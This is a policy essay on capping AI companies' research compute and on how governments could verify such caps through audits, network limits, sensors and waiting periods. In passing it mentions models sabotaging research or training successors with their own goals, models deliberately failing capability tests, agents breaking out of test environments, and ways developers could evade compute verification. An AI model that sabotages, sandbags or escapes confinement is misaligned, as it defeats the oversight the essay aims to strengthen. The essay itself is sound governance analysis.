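By itself, a group can perform 1.6×10^24 FLOP in a year. At that rate it would take more than 60 years to reach 10^26, though it would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 in about seven and a half months. Developers can also reduce how much data they exchange, so the limit would need a wide margin.

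*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a related danger, that a developer might smuggle out a model's practice attempts for reinforcement learning among its legitimate answers. Inspectors could recompute the answers and compare them with what the chips actually sent, leaving less than 0.01% of the connection's capacity for hidden data. The post estimates that this and similar measures might take about a year to implement, and that developers would then need at least another year to find algorithms that got around them, if they could find any. The estimate for developers assumes that AI is not speeding up research, but people would probably want such an agreement most when AI is speeding it up.

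Network limits do little to check compliance with a budget. If the example developer's fleet consisted of groups like these, it could still run 7,800 separate experiments at once, and a limit on the connections would not show whether it was using 15% of the chips for research or all of them. Network limits are therefore a good addition to a budget with a sublimit on the largest run, but they can't replace the accounts.

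### Readiness and confidentiality

| Method | Detecting large runs | Full accounting | Readiness | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company logs with an outside audit | Declared runs | Yes | Soon, if companies cooperate | Potentially code, data and research plans |
| Visits to count chips | Shows which sites are large enough | Inventory only | Now | Number of chips and layout of the site |
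| Satellites | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Large gaps in the inventory | Now | Little more than the size of the site |
| Chips that report their location | Shows where chips are close together | Inventory only | Needs new or modified hardware | Possibly only a general location |
| Network limits | Prevents them | No | Perhaps a year | Very little |
| Network taps | Yes | Yes | Not ready | A summary agreed in advance, if the design works |
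| Power and other sensors | Yes | Total use | Not ready | Power use over time |
| Records made by the chip | Yes | Yes | Not ready, and may require replacing chips | Potentially everything the chip does |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Yes | Now | Whatever staff may disclose |

Chips could report their location by replying to servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives within two thousandths of a second of a server's request, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from that server. The main weakness is that someone who extracted the secret key a chip uses to prove its identity could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

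Most of the technical methods have been a few years from completion for some time. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judged that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. The author, who is not an expert, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, operators could turn the data centres back on.

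The lack of mature verification technology affects budgets more than bans. Inspectors need no new technology to confirm that a data centre is off, but a state cannot yet confirm that a rival's data centre uses 15% of its compute for one purpose and 85% for others. Human inspectors could do some of this work in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, if governments are willing to grant that access.

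Governments will grant less access if they fear theft. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which MIRI hosts, describes a design meant to reduce that fear. Network taps send data into a sealed environment, which analyses it and releases only a statement in a format both sides have agreed on. Neither side has to trust any digital component the other supplies, because several copies repeat each calculation and check one another's results. For a budget, the statement could give only the total number of operations and the share used for research. The main difficulty would be getting a machine to classify research correctly when neither government could look at the unclear cases.

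False alarms could do as much damage as missed violations. If inspectors ran a daily check at 500 sites, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 180 false alarms a year. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that an agreement will collapse if governments treat every technical fault as cheating, and that deterrence weakens if they excuse every anomaly as a fault. It recommends testing the equipment beforehand to learn what typically causes false alarms. The two sides should also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice. A budget can leave more time for these investigations than a per-run limit, because a few extra days of ordinary research do limited harm, while a suspicious large run may be close to finished.

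### Sites, staff and records

The example developer might have 20 data centres with 50,000 H100-equivalents each. If a team of four spent a week at each site every quarter, the visits would take 320 person-weeks a year, or the work of about seven full-time inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, including those that do no AI work. An international agreement that covered 1,000 sites on the same schedule would need about 360 inspectors. If it covered every data centre above 0.1 megawatts, of which there are 10,000 to 30,000, it would need roughly 3,600 to 10,700.

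Reviewing the records takes more people than visiting the buildings. At an average of 1,000 chip-hours per job, the example developer's capabilities research would produce about 220,000 log entries every two weeks. Spending half an hour on each would occupy about 1,400 people full time, while a sample of 1,000 jobs would need six or seven. An audit therefore has to rely on software for most of the classification.

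METR's outside assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. At that pace, one team could finish four or five assessments a year, while Dean and Larsen want 26 disclosures from every company. To keep up, auditors would probably have to work at the company permanently, with direct access to the logs, instead of starting again for each report.

Auditors can examine evidence that a company does not publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR had seen it and could base its conclusions on it. Audits of a compute budget could work the same way, with the public getting percentages and error estimates and auditors seeing the code and data behind them. Outsiders would have to trust the auditors. The more serious problem would be a company that restricted what auditors could examine, as Anthropic did when it dropped the check of its split between capabilities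 and safety work.

An audit firm that served several leading developers would also know most of the industry's secrets, making it a target for spies. It could reduce this risk by assigning a separate team to each company and having each team read code only on that company's premises, and only for the jobs in the sample. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification can leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Their safeguards include focusing on large-scale compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

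### The first outside auditors

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The reported terms do not appear to include compute disclosures. The agreement could still provide much of what an allocation audit needs, because all six companies develop AI models and Nvidia also knows how many chips it has sold to each buyer.

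The quality of these audits is uncertain. An auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors too, partly to protect those who do the work properly from cheaper competitors who don't. This is a danger when companies choose and pay their own auditors, since a firm that asks for every log entry will be more expensive and less welcome than one that accepts a summary. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This may affect compute accounts less than tests of a model's behaviour, because counting chip-hours changes little from one model to the next. However, classifying the work will get harder as agents do more of it.

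Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first audit contracts may not reflect them. A company that expects to disclose its compute allocation should give its auditor the right to see job logs, chip purchases and rental contracts from the start. The auditor could then practise on a few months of records before any budget depended on the result, and find out whether an error of 6% is realistic.

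## Weighing the costs and the alternatives

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% share cap would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on what customers, researchers and companies would give up, and on whether another rule could gain as much time with smaller losses.

### Customers and researchers

Customers would gain at first. In Dean and Larsen's second allocation, capabilities research falls to 20% of chip time and customers' share rises to 51%. The example developer would then serve customers with 510,000 H100-equivalents instead of 210,000, about 2.4 times as many. Prices would probably fall. But if the fleet grows fourfold a year, customers would have had that much capacity within eight months anyway.

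Customers' losses build up more slowly. If progress depended only on research compute, the cut from 66% to 20% would eventually make each new model about ten months late. The economist Li Gan assumes that, in a period of very fast progress, better models make each unit of customer compute ten times as useful within 18 months. At an even rate of improvement, customers with 2.4 times the capacity would break even if models were about seven months late, and longer delays would leave them worse off. The break-even delay would be longer for customers who mainly need more of today's models and shorter for those waiting for a model that can do something new.

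A developer's researchers would compete for a fixed compute allowance. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 1% of the example developer's normal research compute, but 5% of what a 15% cap would leave. Each large model would displace more of the other research, and managers would probably drop the expensive, uncertain projects first. That could be a loss, because some of those projects would have led to safer designs.

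AI agents would compete with experiments for chips. If agents did all the research labour, Greenblatt's formula implies that the developer should use 55% of its allowance on agents and 45% on experiments. Human researchers' thinking uses none of the allowance, so a cap that covers agents makes those researchers more valuable. Companies would have a reason to hire more of them, which would offset part of the slowdown.

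### Large companies and newcomers

How a budget affects competition depends on how the regulator divides it. Suppose the example developer has a rival with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a third company opens with a fleet of the same size after the baseline year. All three would normally use 66% of their compute for capabilities R&D. Their yearly research, in FLOP, would be:

| | No rule | Fixed total of 2×10^27 each | A quarter of past use | Share cap of 15% |
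|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example developer | 8.2×10^27 | 2×10^27 | 2.1×10^27 | 1.9×10^27 |
| Smaller rival | 8.2×10^26 | 8.2×10^26 | 2.1×10^26 | 1.9×10^26 |
| Newcomer | 8.2×10^26 | 8.2×10^26 | 0 | 1.9×10^26 |

The fixed total affects only the largest company, while quotas based on past use protect that company's lead and shut out the newcomer completely. The EU Emissions Trading System, which also based allowances on past activity, keeps a reserve for new factories, and a compute regulator would need something similar. Letting companies trade their budgets would help less, because a leading developer might refuse to sell to a company that could overtake it.

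A share cap is hardest on companies with few customers, even though it sets the same percentage for everyone. Z.ai spent about 95% of its compute budget on R&D in early 2025. A 15% cap would leave a company with that split 16% of its research compute and, with labour unchanged, 44% of its research speed. A company that divided its compute evenly between research and customers would keep 30% of its research compute and 58% of its speed. Start-ups usually have to do research before they have anything to sell, so a share cap would protect established companies unless it exempted an initial amount of everyone's compute.

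### Getting more from each operation

A cap written in FLOP gives companies an extra reason to improve their algorithms, which makes the cap weaken faster. When a company's chip fleet grows fourfold a year, its researchers can often solve a problem by waiting for more chips, so they don't have to look very hard for ways to save compute. Under a cap, finding such savings becomes the main way to make progress.

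Suppose efficiency would grow 1.75-fold a year under a cap if researchers kept their old priorities. After two years, a constant budget would achieve what originally required about three times as much compute. If scarcity raised the growth to 2.5-fold a year, the multiple would be about six. To offset these gains, the regulator would have to cut the budget by 43% a year in the first case and 60% in the second.

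Companies already have strong reasons to save compute, since it is their largest expense, so a budget may add little incentive. Some methods for saving compute can also be proven only in large experiments, which a cap would make scarce. But a regulator can't know in advance how fast efficiency gains will weaken a budget, so it should measure efficiency every few months instead of writing a rate of decline into the law.

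### Taking safety compute from customers or from research

A government that wants more compute for safety research could take it from capabilities research, by capping capabilities R&D, or from customers. Gan has built an economic model to compare the two. The model follows one company for 18 months, from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Normally the company gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its fleet of chips doubles every six months.

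The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. In each month, the hazard is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the risk from using models at the current level for a month, k is the risk from each step to a more capable level, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is

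P = 1 − e^(−H).

Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level, but the company also spends longer at every dangerous level. Research speed varies with the square root of research compute. Halving research's share of compute delays the company by only 4.1 months, because its fleet keeps growing in the meantime.

Customers lose something whether the compute for safety comes from them or from capabilities research. If it comes from them, they have less compute during the 18 months. If it comes from research, they wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will release when it ends. How much this delay hurts them depends on how much compute they can use at that point. Gan puts the threshold at 63.5% of all compute. If customers would get more than that after research ends, they lose less by giving up compute now. If they would get less, capabilities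 research should give up some compute too.

In the baseline simulation, customers may lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Moving that compute to safety research at a constant rate would raise safety's share of compute from 5% to almost 15%. Spending more of the safety compute early works better, because knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that follows. With this timing, the added safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting probability is lower.

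The policy roughly halves H in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, because Gan assumes safety research is about equally effective in both. The assumption comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which a system of safety cases reduces the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that drop as the effect of a twelve-month pause and works out how productive safety research would have to be to cause it. On this calculation, each month of safety work at the normal 5% share removes about 8% of all later danger. Nobody has measured this figure, and if the true one is much lower, extra safety compute achieves much less.

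The results also depend on other assumptions. The model assumes that half of the progress on safety needs no dedicated compute, so nearly tripling safety's share of compute speeds up learning by only 36%. It also assumes that the danger ends when the 18 months of progress are complete, and that competitors don't react, although it limits every delay to twelve months to represent a rival that could catch up.

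For compute budgets, the most important assumption is that research uses only half of the compute. If its share were above about 64%, taking compute from research would cause the smaller loss, even if customers could use every chip that research released. The example developer is just above that threshold, at 66%. Gan estimates from Anthropic's figures that paying customers receive at most 27 to 38% of its compute spending. At least 62 to 73% therefore goes to other uses, but these include safety research. Real companies may therefore be close to the threshold. A larger sacrifice also favours taking compute from research, because each further chip that customers give up is a greater loss to them than the last.

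### Delaying the use of new models in research

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would rather block the internal use of new models than move compute away from research. Hubinger mainly has in mind a system in which companies assess the risks before using a new model internally. Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, replied that they slightly prefer caps but think people should push for whichever policy is more feasible.

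The AI Futures Project points out that a misaligned model used for AI research could sabotage the work or train its successor to share its own goals, and that delaying that use postpones the point at which a model could do this. The public would also probably get access to each model before the company used it for research, so outsiders would have time to find its problems. The delay has its largest effect if AI can speed up research dramatically, so people who doubt that it can should have less reason to object.

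Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a rule on 30 November 2026. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the idea but estimated that the periods were too short:

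| Policy | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Share cap of 15% from January 2027 | About a year | The intelligence explosion |

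Gould and Bostock (2026) got similar results for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The delay is modest because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. It is still about twice as long as the wait because slower research also delays the next model. If each day of a longer wait still added 1.7 to 2.1 days of delay, a company would have to wait six or seven months to match the 15% cap. The AI Futures Project has suggested a nine-month wait.

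Whether a waiting period worked would depend on its details. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. For at least ten days, and possibly up to 90, they could then use that version only for safety testing. They could still train it further, because a ban on training would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing and would build up a software overhang. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to stop another model already causing damage.

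A simpler rule would let companies use only publicly released models for research. Brinton calculates in *If it's not safe for the public* that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capabilities index between late February and late September 2026. The rule would end that advantage without requiring anyone to count days, though Brinton doesn't think it would slow progress enough by itself. The rule could also encourage companies to release models before testing them properly.

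Delaying public releases would be the wrong way to slow research. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that once a misaligned AI fully controls AI research, restricting what its developer releases may come too late to stop it. It also warns that a large gap between internal and public models can be very harmful. A rule that applied only to releases would widen that gap.

Lifland points out that rules on internal use also need compute accounting. Small violations may matter more under these rules than under a cap. A company that hides 1% of its research compute gains very little under a cap, but a new model using that 1% could choose the experiments run on the other 99%. A cap is therefore the better rule to start with, and a waiting period is a useful addition once auditors can tell which model worked on which job.

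### Limits that take effect later

A budget that starts now imposes costs even if AI never speeds up its own development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes an "if-then" approach to avoid this. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift chips and staff from those activities to serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer. Until then, companies would publish information and the government would prepare. For example, IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to receive at least $84 million a year. It also wants a data centre built to show that inspectors can verify everything inside it.

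Progress under IFP's version of pacing could still be much faster than it is today. Many people who would oppose an immediate cap could accept that version. They disagree with supporters of a cap mainly about what will happen, and a threshold lets both sides wait to find out.

It is hard to know when a company has passed the threshold. Suppose the law took effect when AI progress reached twice its earlier rate. METR's estimate for Anthropic was just below that rate, and the margin of error extended above it, so regulators and the company's lawyers could have argued for months over whether the law applied. IFP notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in August. IFP also asks how much time policymakers would have to act if progress remains exponential, but does not answer.

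A share cap could be the "then" part of such a rule. Congress could set the percentage and definitions in advance, require disclosures immediately, and have the cap begin when a specified measurement crosses a threshold. A threshold that companies will cross early would be safer, since a cap that starts too soon delays progress by some months, while one that starts too late may have little effect.

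The AI Futures Project's favourite long-term rule limits risk itself. Outside assessors with about as much access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might require each company to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below, say, 1% per month. This rewards a company for using safer methods as well as for going slowly. It could also slow research most when AI is strongest, whereas much of the delay from a constant percentage comes earlier.

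But if three companies each ran a 1% risk, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40% in 17 months. The estimates would also depend on judgment, so companies would press assessors to lower them. Amodei similarly prefers to block models that pass certain capability thresholds until safety and security improve. Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is ready for this, and thinks a cap on research compute is more promising for now.

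### Limits on measured capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability p to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p) for the tokens that actually came next, and its perplexity is

perplexity = e^loss.

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Each AI company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

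One clear advantage of such a limit over a compute budget is that a more efficient algorithm can't get around it. If a company reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, it still has to stop at that loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter, Tenobrus, who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency gains.

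Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but a poor basis for a limit on its own. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which accounts for much of its capability. Companies could also game it easily, and a limit on loss would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

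Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this gap matters. Among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity has risen about 52% as fast as the best open models have improved overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it is. A company that could no longer improve its pretraining would probably work much harder on everything else, so the limit could slow progress by less.

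A compute budget and a perplexity limit would work well together because each covers gains that the other misses. The budget covers reinforcement learning and longer answers during research, since both use chips, and the perplexity limit covers efficiency gains in pretraining. The perplexity limit could also replace a sublimit on the largest run. A regulator would still need broader tests, such as Epoch AI's capabilities index, to see whether the combination was working. Companies might train their models to fail those tests on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models on research tasks and checking the companies' training records.

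### If rivals abroad keep going

The most common objection to any American limit is that China would catch up. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that the United States leads China by only a few months in research but has about nine times as much AI compute. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good.

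That advantage would offset most of the effect of a cap. Suppose both companies normally use 66% of their compute for research, and only the American one is capped at 15%. It would have about 80% as much research compute as its rival and, by a square-root rule like Parrack's, would progress about 90% as fast. A three-month lead would last for more than two years. With a cap of 19%, the two companies would have about the same amount of research compute.

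This calculation leaves out copying. Parrack argues that the American lead means little if China can steal model weights or train on American models' answers, and that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. The AI Futures Project adds that an American slowdown would also slow China, which would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new algorithms to steal. That argument applies to a Chinese company that relies heavily on American work, but less to one that could lead by itself.

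The Chinese government might also combine several companies' chips in one project. Four companies the size of the one in Parrack's comparison would together have more compute than their American competitor, and all of it could go to research. Export controls could fail too. Judging by the numbers, the United States can probably tolerate a delay of about a year, but not a cap that lasts many years while China has none. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress and therefore probably an agreement with China.

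*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic and international limits, though less so about domestic ones. It notes that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have unusual leverage because the most advanced AI needs so much compute from one narrow supply chain.

Racing also causes delays. Parrack points out that OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents broke out of test environments. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks, but it seems unlikely to avoid enough of them to make up for a year's delay.

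### Delayed benefits and misused power

IFP warns against slowing AI without careful thought, because better models could bring economic growth and new cures. If AI finds a treatment in 2030 that it would otherwise have found in 2029, people who could have lived will die during the delay. Extra capacity for today's models could prevent those deaths only if the models are already good enough to find the treatment and lack only chips.

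A cap can still bring other benefits forward, because companies could use the freed chips to apply existing models more widely, including in medicine and cyber defence. IFP also argues that fast progress may not be sustainable without safety, since a disaster could frighten politicians into banning new data centres. But this argument depends on how likely a disaster is. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in ten thousand should reject a one-year delay, but someone who accepts even the lower figure in Gan's model should probably support it.

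Governments could also abuse the power to limit AI. According to the AI Futures Project, a compute cap is harder to abuse than a system of risk assessments because the same percentage applies to every leading company, so officials can't easily use it to punish one of them. IFP makes resistance to misuse one of its five criteria for early policies and gives the concentration of power in a few companies as an example of what to avoid.

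The danger remains under a cap, because officials still have to interpret the definitions. In an earlier example, the developer had 100,000 H100-equivalents doing research that mixed safety and capabilities. Its allowance under a 15% cap would be 150,000, so a regulator that changed its mind about mixed research could take away two thirds of it. Published rulings, identical definitions for every company and a quick route to the courts would reduce this risk. An expiry date for the cap would also help, although companies might then wait for the cap to expire.

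### Agreements between companies

Companies that agreed among themselves to limit research could break competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law specifically forbids agreements that limit "technical development". In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

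The carmakers' agreements made their products dirtier, while an agreement on AI would aim to make products safer. That difference may not protect the AI agreement in an American court. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that an engineering society could not justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public.

A budget set by law avoids most of this problem, because each company obeys the government instead of making a deal with its competitors. A company can also adopt a limit on its own, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. The legal risk of Pachocki's "common limits" depends on how companies adopt them. It would be low if each company chose them independently, but if rivals negotiated them together, a court might treat them as an agreement between competitors. Before negotiating, companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review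 letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter would not prevent private lawsuits or action by European regulators, so a lasting agreement would probably need an exemption from legislators.

### The politics of a cap

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects American politicians to try to slow AI at some point, with or without a deal with China. Fast progress or a series of harmful incidents could frighten them into it. If they have no good method ready, Leicht thinks they will choose a blunt one, such as shutting down a company or two, banning new models, or ordering companies to use all their compute for customers.

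Leicht therefore thinks that people who want fast AI progress also have a reason to support a moderate limit, because it might prevent something close to nationalisation. Limits on inputs such as compute are currently popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move some of its compute from research to serving customers. A company whose research is behind gives up less by doing this, and companies may well support whichever limit hurts their competitors most.

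But Leicht also thinks input limits look fairly easy to game, and would combine them in a sequence with safety standards that companies must meet before continuing and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. A share cap is a reasonable first step in such a sequence, because companies could start disclosing their allocations before anyone agreed on a safety standard or a way to measure progress.
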